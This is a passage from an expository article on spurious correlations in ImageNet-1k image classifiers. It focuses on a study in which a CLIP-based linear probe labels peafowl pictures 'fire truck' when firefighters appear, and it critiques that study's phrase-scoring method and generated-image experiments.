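# Firefighters labelled as fire trucks: spurious correlations in ImageNet-1k classifiers and what they show about class definitions

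## How an ImageNet-1k class gets its meaning

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled most of a set of peafowl pictures "fire truck" once the pictures also showed firefighters, although none showed a truck. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) reported this as an example of a spurious correlation, in which the score for a class rises with something that merely tends to accompany the object the class is named after.

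The makers of the dataset took the written definition of "fire truck" from a dictionary. The classifier learned the class without that definition, from photographs that were each labelled with a class number. How far the learned class can differ from the definition depends on how the photographs were labelled.

### From dictionary entry to labelled photographs

ImageNet-1k is the part of a larger collection, ImageNet, used in a yearly image recognition competition called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Researchers mostly use the 2012 version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images and 50 validation images.

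Each class corresponds to one entry in WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into "synsets" and gives each synset a short definition, or gloss. The synset determines which sense of a word the class refers to. For example, WordNet has separate synsets for crane the bird and crane the machine, and ImageNet-1k has a class for each. ImageNet's class list has the truck as "fire engine, fire truck", among the vehicles. WordNet defines it as any of various large trucks that take firemen and equipment to a fire. This definition mentions the crew only as something the truck carries, so a firefighter on foot doesn't meet it, although an empty fire truck in its garage does.

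According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the makers collected photographs from the web by sending the synonyms in each synset to several image search engines, in English and in translations that included Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The gloss played a small part. When it contained a word from the parent synset, the makers added that word to the query, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". Each photograph therefore had a label before anyone had looked at it, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call the proposed label in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*.

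Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw candidate images with the synset's definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the images that contained an object of the class. The makers encouraged them to accept an image even if the scene was cluttered, the object was partly hidden or there were several objects. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each class, and the makers used these votes to determine how much agreement the class needed. For example, an image needs more votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat than as a cat. The makers added an image once it had a convincing majority.

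Nobody asked the workers what else was in the picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that they saw no alternative labels, and Tsipras and colleagues add that the workers did not know what the other classes were. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five annotation errors, a precision of 99.7%. That is a good result for the question the workers had to answer, such as whether a fire engine is in the picture, but it doesn't measure how many of those pictures also contain a crew.

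Each image has one label, even if it shows several objects. When Tsipras and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 validation images, they found that 2,156 contained objects from at least two of the 1,000 classes. In 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. For example, pictures in the class "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet, even though "military uniform" is also a class. Classifiers still tend to answer "pickelhaube". According to the study, they have probably learned that pickelhaube pictures often contain uniforms, while pictures labelled "military uniform" don't often contain a pickelhaube. This helps them on ImageNet but may fail on other images.

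ImageNet-1k has a class for the uniform but none for the firefighter. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) count three classes of people among the 1,000: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The alphabetical list that Russakovsky and colleagues print runs from "fire engine" through "fire screen" and "fireboat" to "flagpole", with no entry for "firefighter" or "fireman".

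Yang and colleagues used a face detector, with human correction, and found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images (17%). The share was 35.3% for wheeled vehicles, a group of 44 classes. That figure is not specific to fire engines, and counting faces misses people who have turned away from the camera. Păduraru and colleagues state that firefighters frequently appear together with fire trucks in ImageNet. The reverse proportion, the share of images showing a firefighter that are labelled "fire engine", matters more for a classifier. That share could well be much higher in ImageNet-1k than among photographs in general, because none of the searches behind the 1,000 classes was for firefighters as such.

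### From photograph to prediction

A classifier of the usual kind works in two stages. First a neural network turns the image $x$ into a list of $D$ numbers, the image vector $\phi(x)$. The final layer then holds, for each class $k$, a weight vector $w_k$ of the same length and a constant $b_k$, and computes a score for the class, its logit:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

Because the logit is a sum, some features can make up for the absence of others. Suppose that ladders, red bodywork, helmets and reflective jackets all add to the score for "fire engine". A picture with enough helmets and jackets can then score high with no truck in it, because the sum doesn't require any one feature to be present. This shows that the error is possible, not that every network makes it. The earlier layers could in principle produce numbers that respond to a helmet only when a truck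 is also present, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has learned to do this.

A further step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The 1,000 probabilities always add up to one, and the list has no entry for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one class's logit is 10 higher than each of the other 999, its probability is about 96%, whether the logits are 10 and 0 or −40 and −50. A 96% probability for "fire engine" therefore means that the picture fits that class much better than it fits "tench", "bagel" or anything else on the list, though it may still fit "fire engine" badly.

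Training sets the weights. For a photograph with label $y$, the procedure adjusts them so as to reduce the loss $-\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the labelled class gets a high probability. In the simplest version (plain gradient descent, with a step size $\eta$), one photograph changes the weights of class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k(x)\bigr)\,\phi(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 if $k$ is the photograph's label and 0 otherwise. A photograph labelled "fire engine" adds a multiple of its whole image vector to the fire engine weights, including whatever part of the vector comes from the crew. A photograph with any other label subtracts a multiple of its vector, in proportion to the probability it wrongly gave to "fire engine". To take the firefighters back out of the weights, training needs that subtraction, and so it needs counterexamples: photographs that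 show firefighters under some other label. Pictures of fire engines without a crew strengthen the truck's share of the weights, but they do not directly push the firefighters' share down.

The gloss helped to widen some of the image searches and guided the workers who checked the images. After that, each label was an integer, such as 84 for peafowl, which the class list calls "peacock". Ordinary training uses only these integers as labels, so deleting the names and definitions would not change it.

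The classifier in the peafowl case differs in that its training started from the class names. Păduraru and colleagues built it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pairs of images and captions to place pictures and text in one shared vector space, where a photograph lies close to a phrase that describes it. They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a single layer of class weights on top of it, known as a linear probe. Each weight vector started as CLIP's vector for the name of the class, so this classifier did use the words "fire truck", along with whatever associations CLIP had formed from captions, but not the gloss. Training on the labelled photographs then adjusted the weights. All the vectors have length one, and the logit is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the image vector and the weight vector, so a lead of 10 points corresponds to a difference of only 0.1 in the cosine.

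### Correlated, spurious and harmful cues

The class object is the thing a class is named after, in this case the fire truck. A core feature is a visual attribute of that object, such as the ladder on the truck's roof. Firefighters are neither the class object nor a core feature.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) admit that a spurious feature is difficult to define properly and offer a working definition using sets. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some cue $s$.

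The cue is *correlated* with the class when $C_k \cap S$ and $S \setminus C_k$ are both non-empty, that is, when some images show the object with the cue and others show the cue without the object. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, since one image of each kind would satisfy it. The paper also requires that the cue occur frequently with the class object, which is much more restrictive. Correlation in this sense depends only on the images, not on any classifier.

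The cue becomes *spurious* when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people use context too. Someone who sees a hazy red shape behind a row of firefighters can reasonably guess that it is a fire engine. A spurious cue is *harmful* when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class even though the class object is absent.

Păduraru and colleagues use a different definition. For them, a classifier has learned a spurious correlation if the presence of a concept causally unrelated to a class significantly raises or lowers the predicted probabilities. A cue can meet that definition without ever changing the classifier's final answer, so the two groups' counts of spurious cues measure different things.

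Neuhaus and colleagues describe two forms of harmful cue. One is a *spurious class extension*, in which the classifier predicts class $k$ on $C_k \cup S$ when it should do so only on $C_k$. In their example, classifiers label a bird feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is there. Such errors can go unnoticed in ordinary testing because the validation images come from the same process as the training images and may include few or no feeders without hummingbirds.

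The other form is the *spurious shared feature*, a cue that occurs with two classes, $k$ and $l$, but in more of the training images for $k$. The classifier associates the cue with $k$ and then predicts $k$ on $C_l \cap S$, where the right answer is $l$. For example, jets of water occur with both fireboats and fountains. If more of the fireboat training images have them, the classifier may label a fountain spraying water "fireboat". One cue can produce both errors at once, as when a classifier labels a bee on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird".

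The peafowl pictures are better explained as a class extension than as a shared feature. They lie in $S \setminus C_k$, where class extensions can be seen, because they show firefighters but no truck. They also contain an object of another class, but firefighters would be a shared feature only if they also appeared in the peafowl training images, and there is no reason to think they do. The class extension seems strong enough to override a clearly visible bird.

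### Three tests

Experiments on spurious cues in ImageNet-1k use very different methods, but their pictures fall into three arrangements, and the correct answer depends on the arrangement.

| Picture | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cue alone | Firefighters, no truck | None of the 1,000 classes, unless something else in the picture has one |
| The cue beside an object of another class | Firefighters and a peafowl, no truck | "Peacock" |
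| The class object without the cue | A fire truck with no crew | "Fire engine" |

When an image shows the cue without the class object, accuracy is of little use as a measure, because usually none of the classes is correct. It is more informative to record which wrong class the classifier predicts and with what probability. Scattered, low-probability guesses for pictures of firefighters mean only that the pictures fall outside the classifier's classes, but if it repeatedly predicts "fire engine" with high probability, the cue is harmful by the definition above. The pictures also need to be checked for objects from other classes. For example, "gasmask" is one of the 1,000 classes and would be correct for a firefighter wearing one.

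A classifier with no class for firefighters arguably makes a sensible choice when it labels one "fire engine", the closest available class. This defence is much weaker when the cue appears beside an object of another class, because a correct label is then available. That test also needs a baseline, the same kind of object without the cue, to show that the classifier would otherwise have recognised it. The rules of ImageNet's 2012 competition let an algorithm name up to five classes per image, so that it would not lose marks for naming another object that was also present. Under that rule, a classifier that ranked "fire engine" first and "peacock" second would be scored as correct, so the peafowl error shows up only when the first answer alone counts.

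Showing the class object without the cue tests whether the classifier depends on the cue. The standard example, which Neuhaus and colleagues take from earlier work, is a cow on a beach that a classifier fails to recognise because the usual grass is missing. A classifier can pass this test and fail both of the other tests. Such a classifier accepts either a truck or a firefighter as sufficient for the label, so its working version of the class is roughly $C_k \cup S$, the class extension. If it labelled firefighters "fire engine" and also failed on trucks without a crew, the problem would be more serious, because it would be relying on the firefighters and would have learned little about the truck.

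## Reading spurious cues from the classifier's weights

Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet-1k and compared its weights for "fire truck" with several hundred thousand short phrases. Phrases about firefighters ranked highest, so the researchers found the cue without using any misclassified pictures. Because training adds whole image vectors to the class weights, firefighters who often appear beside fire trucks should affect those weights, whether or not any test image shows firefighters alone.

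The method first circulated in October 2024 as ConceptDrift, named for the drift of the class weights during training. Păduraru and colleagues later renamed it BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings) and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### A classifier that starts from the class names

The main experiments with BEE use a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. The weights of a linear probe would normally start from random numbers. Because BEE starts them from the class names, it is possible to see how far the photographs have pulled each weight vector away from its name. In bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, a blog post that accompanies the code, the authors define the drift of class $k$ as

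$$\Delta w_k = w_k^{*} - w_k^{(0)}$$

where $w_k^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $w_k^{*}$ the trained one. The drift is the sum of all the small steps that individual photographs cause.

The weight vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so one can encode a phrase with CLIP and measure the cosine similarity between its vector and the weights of a class. This isn't directly possible for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, because it has no text vectors in the same space as its image vectors.

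Preparing ImageNet, a one-time step, took 12 hours, and training a probe then took about two minutes on a single graphics card.

### From captions to candidate phrases

The phrases come from the dataset's images. A captioning model describes each image, and the captions are split into short runs of words, such as "bird sitting on a boat". Many of these phrases name a class. They are filtered out before scoring because the weights for "fire truck" should be close to the words "fire truck", so a match between them doesn't reveal a spurious cue.

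For ImageNet, the filter uses only WordNet. It reduces each word to its dictionary form and treats the word as class-related if it appears in a class name or is a more general or more specific term for any class. In a dataset with a class for birds, for example, "pelican" would count as class-related because a pelican is a kind of bird. The filter deletes the class-related words from each phrase and keeps the rest, unless only words like "the" and "of" remain. The surviving phrases are called class-neutral concepts.

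They used a more careful procedure on three smaller datasets: Waterbirds (land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds), CelebA (celebrity faces labelled by hair colour) and CivilComments (online comments labelled offensive or not). First, a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removed mentions of the classes from each phrase. One example in its instructions turns "a golden retriever with a bone" into "bone". They then applied the WordNet filter, which left 294 candidates for Waterbirds, 280 for CelebA and 587 for CivilComments. They skipped the language model for ImageNet, probably because there were too many candidates; 368,170 remained.

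### Scoring a phrase

Write $M(c)$ for CLIP's text vector for the phrase $c$. The score of the phrase for class $k$ is

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector and the minimum runs over all classes, including $k$. All the vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine. The score is the gap between the phrase's similarity to class $k$ and its similarity to whichever class it resembles least.

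An invented example with three classes and three-dimensional vectors shows the effect of the subtraction:

| Phrase and its vector | Fire truck (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Fireboat (0, 0.6, 0.8) | Doormat (0, 0, 1) | Score for fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "firefighters" (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "sunny day" (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The similarity between "firefighters" and fire truck is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Subtracting the similarity to the least similar class, doormat, which is 0, leaves a score of 0.96. "Sunny day" has a similarity of 0.74 to fire truck, but it is nearly as similar to every other class, so the subtraction removes most of that.

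A phrase can have a positive score for one class even when it is more similar to another. In the example, "firefighters" also scores 0.48 for fireboat. The blog post gives a stricter formula, which subtracts the largest similarity among the other classes instead of the smallest similarity overall. With that formula, the fireboat score would be 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, and no phrase could have a positive score for more than one class. With only two classes, the formulas agree on every positive score, which may explain the discrepancy.

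The published lists must come from the paper's version of the formula, because the stricter version can't give one phrase positive scores for two classes. "Crochet squares" scores 0.283 for crossword and 0.315 for doormat, and "markers" scores 0.361 for ballpoint pen and 0.339 for eraser. The listed phrases therefore lie much closer to their class than to some other class, which is a weaker property than bit-ml's "uniquely aligned".

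The opposite score, for phrases that count against class $k$, is a phrase's highest similarity to any class minus its similarity to class $k$. With only two classes, the two scores coincide because whatever favours one class counts equally against the other. The paper suggests using the negative phrases to decide which new pictures to collect. If "firefighters" counted heavily against "peacock", photographs of peacocks with firefighters, labelled "peacock", would be useful counterexamples.

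The last step is to choose where each list ends. BEE sorts a class's scores from highest to lowest, smooths the curve, draws a straight line between its ends, and cuts the list where the curve is furthest from the line. Suppose eight phrases score 0.34, 0.32, 0.29, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. The line falls by 0.04 at each rank, so at the fourth phrase it is at 0.22, while the curve is at 0.15. This gap of 0.07 is the largest, so BEE cuts the list at the fourth phrase, just after the high scores end.

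Păduraru and colleagues tested this rule on Waterbirds by adding the selected phrases to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and classifying the images without any training. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 50.3% with the adaptive cut, 46.3% with a fixed list of 30 phrases and 46.1% with the top fifth of candidates. The rule thus seems better than an arbitrary cutoff, at least with two classes and a few hundred candidates, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a thousand times as many candidates.

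### What the lists contain

The paper prints lists for nine ImageNet classes as illustrations. The table gives a selection from six of them.

| Class | Phrases and scores |
|---|---|
| Fire truck | "firefighter spraying" 0.342, "group of firefighters" 0.335, "hydrant spraying" 0.268, "farmall parked" 0.259, "flames painted" 0.254 |
| Crossword | "man reading a newspaper" 0.290, "crochet squares" 0.283, "checkerboard" 0.238 |
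| American lobster | "pasta with shrimp" 0.315, "adirondack sitting" 0.312, "shrimp and pasta" 0.308, "seafood" 0.281 |
| Ballpoint pen | "wearing a pilot" 0.363, "markers" 0.361, "sharpie" 0.346, "notepad" 0.323 |
| Bald eagle | "osprey flying" 0.289, "osprey" 0.274, "row of american flags" 0.265, "emu standing" 0.238 |
| Coffeemaker | "kettle sitting on" 0.437, "thermos" 0.408, "kettle" 0.405, "stovetop maker" 0.377 |

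Seven of the eleven phrases printed for fire truck are about firefighters, but they are hardly seven separate findings, since they include both "firefighter wearing" and "firefighter wearing a". Singular and plural forms were deliberately kept separate, because a plural could reveal that something always appears in groups. "Firefighters" (0.331) scores higher than "firefighter" (0.315), which would fit photographs of whole crews, but the difference is small.

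Of the things named in the remaining fire truck phrases, a hydrant could plausibly appear near a fire engine. Farmall is a make of tractor, often red, so "farmall parked" may be there because the tractors look like fire engines, even if the two never appear together. "Flames painted" and "dashboard with flames" sound more like customised cars, and may have been included because the class name contains the word "fire".

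The crossword list also mixes context with visual resemblance. Newspapers print crosswords, so a man reading a newspaper is context in the same sense as a fire crew. Crochet squares form a grid like the puzzle's, but few people photograph the two together. If a picture of crochet did raise the score for "crossword", crochet would be a spurious cue by the definition used here, since it isn't a crossword. But the cause would be its resemblance to the puzzle, so removing newspapers from the training photographs wouldn't help.

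For American lobster, the cue is shrimp and pasta, which might share a plate or a menu with lobster. Păduraru and colleagues took this from the list as a second cue to test on generated images, alongside firefighters.

### What the filter lets through

If these lists are meant to contain only things unrelated to the class, some of the phrases don't belong. The bald eagle list includes the osprey, a bird of prey that resembles a bald eagle. The rule excludes only terms that are more general or more specific than the class in WordNet's hierarchy, and "osprey" is neither. Kettles remain on the coffeemaker list for the same reason, as do markers and the Sharpie, a brand of marker, on the ballpoint pen list. A classifier that labels an osprey "bald eagle" has confused two similar birds, whereas the American flag entries further down the same list may well show that it has learned to associate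 eagles with something that accompanies them.

Deleting words causes a different problem, because the filter can remove the word that identifies the class and still leave a recognisable description of the object. "Stovetop maker" is almost certainly what remained of "stovetop coffee maker" after the filter removed "coffee", which also occurs in the class name "coffee mug". A stovetop coffee maker is a coffeemaker, so the phrase describes the class object. The doormat list includes "floor with a welcome" at 0.325, which was presumably "floor with a welcome mat".

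Deletion can also change a phrase's meaning. "Wearing a pilot", the highest-scoring phrase for ballpoint pen, probably lost a noun such as "uniform", since ImageNet-1k has a class for military uniforms. Pilot is also a brand of pen, and CLIP may have placed the shortened phrase near pens for that reason. If so, the high score does not come from aviators appearing in photographs of pens. "Adirondack sitting", on the lobster list, probably began as a reference to an Adirondack chair. Without "chair", "Adirondack" suggests the mountain region in New York State, and the phrase may be linked to lobsters only because both are associated with the same part of the United States.

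The filter fails to remove some words that its rules should exclude. "Vases and vases" scores 0.376 for coffeemaker, although "vase" is an ImageNet-1k class. The coffeemaker list also contains "kettle kettle", "kettle kettle kettle" and "kettle kettle kettle kettle", each with its own score.

The paper acknowledges that weak filtering could let class-related phrases through, but reports that its experiments did not show this at scale, and cites the drops in accuracy that the selected phrases caused. Those drops support the phrases tested on images, but they don't show how many of the others are genuine. Errors appear even at the top of the lists, where osprey ranks first for bald eagle and kettle ranks first for coffeemaker. The language model might have removed some of these phrases. Replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Waterbirds changed worst-group accuracy in the prompt test only from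 50.3% to 49.5%, so the choice of model made little difference there. That comparison doesn't show what happens on ImageNet without a language model.

The filter can also remove too much. It deletes words related to any of the 1,000 classes, so an object that has its own class can't easily appear as a cue for another. For example, it is well documented that uniforms appear alongside the helmet in "pickelhaube" photographs, but the filter would delete "uniform" because it is a more general term for the class "military uniform". Firefighters could show up on the fire truck list partly because ImageNet-1k has no class for them.

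### From a phrase to an effect on images

BEE's main advantage is that it needs no counterexamples. B2T, which searches the captions of misclassified validation images for words that suggest a spurious cue, can find a cue only if some validation image shows it without the object it usually accompanies. ImageNet's validation images may contain hardly any firefighters without a truck. BEE can still find the cue, because the weights already reflect what the training photographs had in common.

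Counting which things appear together in the training photographs also requires no counterexamples. SpLiCE (Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) breaks images down into concepts, so users can look for those that are frequent in one class and rare in others. Păduraru and colleagues object that a cue may be common in the data without the classifier having learned it, for instance because the class object itself is easier to recognise. They also expect averages over a large dataset to hide rare cues. Reading the weights avoids both problems, at least for the probe examined.

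It is less clear that everything in the weights came from ImageNet. The score uses the trained weights, which still contain the starting vector:

$$w_k^{*\top} M(c) = w_k^{(0)\top} M(c) + \Delta w_k^{\top} M(c)$$

Suppose the fire truck vector in the invented example started at (1, 0, 0) and the other two class vectors did not change during training. "Firefighters" would have scored 0.60 before any training on labelled photographs, and training would have added the other 0.36. The published score is the total of the two. CLIP learned from captions, in which firefighters and fire trucks presumably also occur together, so some of the 0.342 for "firefighter spraying" was probably there from the start. The same is probably true of the score for osprey and bald eagle. Scoring only the change during training would better show what ImageNet contributed.

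Waterbirds provides a partial check because it was built with known spurious backgrounds. BEE recovers them, ranking "swimming in the water" first for waterbird (0.115) and "forest floor" first for landbird (0.056). The waterbird result is weak evidence, since the class name already contains "water". The landbird list is more convincing because it includes "bamboo forest". Bamboo appears in captions of the photographs, but nothing in the word "landbird" suggests it.

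Păduraru and colleagues think the cues come more from the dataset than from CLIP, but they call formally separating the two an open challenge. To support their view for ImageNet, they argue that the same cues mislead networks trained without CLIP. This is a good argument for the cues they tested on such networks, and it relies on images, not on the phrase scores.

The scores also don't reliably predict how strong an effect will be. "Vases sitting" scores 0.364 for coffeemaker, higher than any firefighter phrase scores for fire truck, though vases are probably not the stronger cue. Scores aren't comparable between datasets either, because the minimum is taken over two classes in Waterbirds and 1,000 in ImageNet. Even within one class, a score of 0.342 is the gap between fire truck and the least similar class, which could be any of the others. Predicting how the classifier will label firefighters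 standing beside a peafowl would require the gap between fire truck and peacock, as well as the effect of the bird.

Text vectors are only a stand-in for image vectors. CLIP tends to place text and images in separate regions of the shared space, an offset known as the modality gap. Shifting the vectors by half the gap to correct for it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy in the Waterbirds prompt test, from 50.3% to 48.7%, so the gap was left uncorrected. The uncorrected text vectors worked better for choosing prompts, but the similarity between a phrase about firefighters and the classifier's weights doesn't measure how much a photograph of firefighters would change the classifier's answer.

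A cue's absence from a list is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it. The captioning model does not describe everything in an image, and BEE can't score a phrase that no caption contains. Low-level cues, such as a particular texture or compression artefact, are hard to put into words. CLIP's image vectors may not encode them at all, though a network trained directly on the pixels could still learn them.

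A probe may rely on different cues than a complete network does. Păduraru and colleagues defend the probe by citing Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023). *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that core and spurious features tend to be linearly separable in a network's final representation. If so, one layer of weights is a reasonable place to look. But training every layer can change the features as well as the weights, and the phrase lists can't show what a network trained that way has learned. Finding out requires testing such networks on pictures of firefighters without a truck. The probe needs the same test, because a phrase score doesn't show how it will label a picture, and Păduraru and colleagues generated thousands of images for this purpose.

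## Generated images that add firefighters to another class

Păduraru and colleagues made their images with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs. They wrote prompts in pairs, one for an animal that has its own ImageNet-1k class and one for the same animal next to a cue that BEE had linked to a different class. If the cue was harmful, the classifier would switch to that class, the induced class, even though nothing in the picture belonged to it.

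They tested three cues this way. "A photo of a peafowl" became "firemen and a peafowl", which should induce "fire truck". A photo of a Bernese mountain dog became "shrimp and pasta near a Bernese Mountain Dog", which should induce "American lobster". A photo of a Mexican hairless dog became one of the dog in the lap of a man sitting in a chair with a newspaper, which should induce "crossword".

The researchers checked the images by hand. This was necessary because FLUX may also have learned to associate firefighters with fire trucks, and could add a truck that wasn't in the prompt. They report that none of the images contains the induced class, but they don't report how many images they discarded.

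The paper gives the number of images as 1,000 per scenario in one place and 1,000 per prompt in another. Only 1,000 per prompt fits the results. If the 1,000 were per scenario, each prompt would have 500 images, and a score of 5.3% would mean 26.5 images. Every published percentage is a whole number of images out of 1,000. With 1,000 images per prompt, random variation in the images FLUX generates shifts a percentage by about three points at most.

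The classifier was the linear probe on CLIP ViT-L/14 that BEE had examined. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which the paper leaves out.

| Picture | Correct class | Induced class | Any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | Fire truck, 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Peafowl and firemen | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% | 1.3% |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | Crossword, 0.0% | 52.5% |
| The same breed with a newspaper reader | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% | 62.5% |
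| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | American lobster, 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same breed with shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% | 52.2% |

Almost 99% of the errors on the peafowl pictures went to just one of the 999 wrong classes, which flaws in the generated images are unlikely to cause. Păduraru and colleagues also cite the pictures without a cue, on which they say the classifier was about as accurate as it usually is on these classes. This is convincing for the peafowl and the Bernese mountain dog, where the classifier made almost no errors. It is harder to judge for the Mexican hairless dog, because accuracy on those pictures was only 47.5% and they don't give the classifier's usual accuracy on that class.

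### Errors that go to neither class

In the other two scenarios, most of the pictures with the cue went to classes that were neither correct nor induced, probably for different reasons.

Without the man reading a newspaper, the classifier put 52.5% of the Mexican hairless dog images in classes other than the correct one or "crossword". It may have confused the dogs with other short-haired breeds, or FLUX may draw the breed badly. Adding the man raised that share by 10 points. The share of correct answers fell by 46.6 points, and "crossword" gained 36.6 points, so it accounts for most of the change even though it received only about a third of the images.

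With the Bernese mountain dog, the share going to other classes rose from 0.2% to 52.2%, so something in the new pictures must be responsible. The food is a likely cause. ImageNet-1k has classes for carbonara and for plates, and a picture of shrimp and pasta may well contain a plate. The answer "plate" would then be correct, although the experiment counts it as an error. The same could happen with the newspaper reader, since the dataset has classes for rocking chairs and folding chairs. Without a breakdown of the remaining answers, it isn't possible to tell how many of them match something in the picture. A spurious cue therefore probably explains only part of the 89.2-point fall.

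The "American lobster" result is ambiguous because ImageNet-1k has no shrimp class, and a cooked shrimp looks something like a small lobster. The classifier could have chosen the lobster class because of that resemblance, without having learned that lobster and pasta appear together. The newspaper result is ambiguous because a generated page could contain something like a crossword grid, though the hand check should have caught clear cases. The peafowl scenario is by far the least ambiguous of the three, because firefighters don't look like trucks or contain them.

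The animals may also have been smaller or partly hidden. A prompt for a photo of a peafowl tends to produce one bird that fills the frame, while a picture of firemen and a peafowl needs room for the firemen. A dog in a man's lap could be partly behind the newspaper. This could explain why the peafowl pictures were misclassified so often, but not why the errors went to "fire truck". The animals were at least recognisable, since the best of the other ImageNet-1k classifiers tested on the same pictures identified 99.7% of the peafowl with firemen and 96.9% of the dogs with shrimp. Păduraru and colleagues report no such results for the newspaper pictures.

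### A second generator and some news photographs

To find out whether the result depended on FLUX, Păduraru and colleagues generated 40 more pictures with ChatGPT-4o. Twenty showed only a peafowl, and the other 20 showed a peafowl and a firefighter but no truck. The classifier labelled all the peafowl-only pictures correctly. It labelled ten of the pictures with a firefighter correctly and the other ten "fire truck".

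This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. With only 20 pictures, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, which is still far above the 5.3% from FLUX, so the two sets of pictures must differ in some way. They may differ in the number of people, because the FLUX prompt asked for "firemen" in the plural, or in the size of the bird, which according to Păduraru and colleagues filled a large part of the ChatGPT-4o pictures that the classifier got wrong. The 93.4% therefore applies only to one generator and one prompt, and another way of drawing the same scene could give a much lower figure.

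They also searched Google News for real photographs with the same cue, and report that these confirmed the ChatGPT-4o statistics. They don't give the number of photographs or errors, or say whether all of the photographs contained a peafowl, so the check can't support an error rate for real photographs. They say they didn't do more because somebody has to find, license and annotate each photograph by hand.

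### Missing controls

The experiment compares images of a peafowl alone with images of a peafowl and firefighters, but includes none of a peafowl with other people. Replacing the firefighters with police officers would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from having any group of people in the picture. Using builders in helmets and reflective jackets would be a harder test. If the classifier also labelled those pictures "fire truck", the cue would be the clothing rather than firefighters specifically. Each control needs only a new prompt and another check by hand.

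FLUX may also have added hoses, smoke or flames that the prompts didn't mention, and "hydrant spraying" was also on BEE's list. Hoses are especially hard to interpret because fire engines carry them, so a classifier could reasonably treat a hose as part of the truck. Pictures of empty-handed firefighters beside a peafowl, and of a hose beside a peafowl with nobody there, would separate the effect of the people from that of their equipment.

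The most informative missing control may be CLIP itself, before any training on ImageNet-1k. CLIP can classify the same pictures without further training by choosing the class name closest to each picture, which is known as zero-shot classification. If zero-shot CLIP labelled most of the peafowl with firemen "fire truck", CLIP's captions would be enough to explain this classifier's error. If it labelled them "peacock", the training on ImageNet-1k must have caused the change. Păduraru and colleagues also tested networks that never used CLIP, and some of them got most of these pictures wrong, so ImageNet-1k probably contributes something. But those results can't show how much of the 93.4% comes from ImageNet-1k and how much from CLIP's captions.

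The scenarios also show firefighters only beside an object of another class. Păduraru and colleagues report no rates for firefighters alone or for fire trucks without a crew, so the experiment doesn't show whether this classifier can recognise a fire truck when no firefighters are in the image.

### Changing one picture instead of making two sets

FLUX generated the pictures with firefighters from scratch, so they show different birds, in different poses and places, from the pictures without firefighters. Using 1,000 images averages out random differences but not those caused by the prompt. If adding firefighters to the prompt also makes the birds smaller, the measured effect includes both changes, and generating more images won't separate them.

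Editing avoids this by starting from one picture $x$ of a peafowl and adding firefighters to get $x'$. The bird, its size and the lighting can all stay the same, so each picture serves as its own control. It is then possible to measure how far the edit moves the classifier from one class towards the other:

$$\Delta = \bigl[f_{\text{truck}}(x') - f_{\text{peacock}}(x')\bigr] - \bigl[f_{\text{truck}}(x) - f_{\text{peacock}}(x)\bigr]$$

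where $f$ is the logit. Suppose "fire truck" is 12 points behind "peacock" in the original picture and 1 point behind after the edit. The classifier still gives the right answer, and a count of errors would miss the effect, but $\Delta$ is 11. If a second edit adds police officers instead and leaves "fire truck" 10 points behind, $\Delta$ for that edit is only 2, so 9 of the 11 points are specific to the firefighters.

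The added firefighters may cover part of the bird, and the editing software may leave traces or make unintended changes. Two older studies of ImageNet classifiers show what image editing can find and how these problems arise.

### Searching for the change that produces a class

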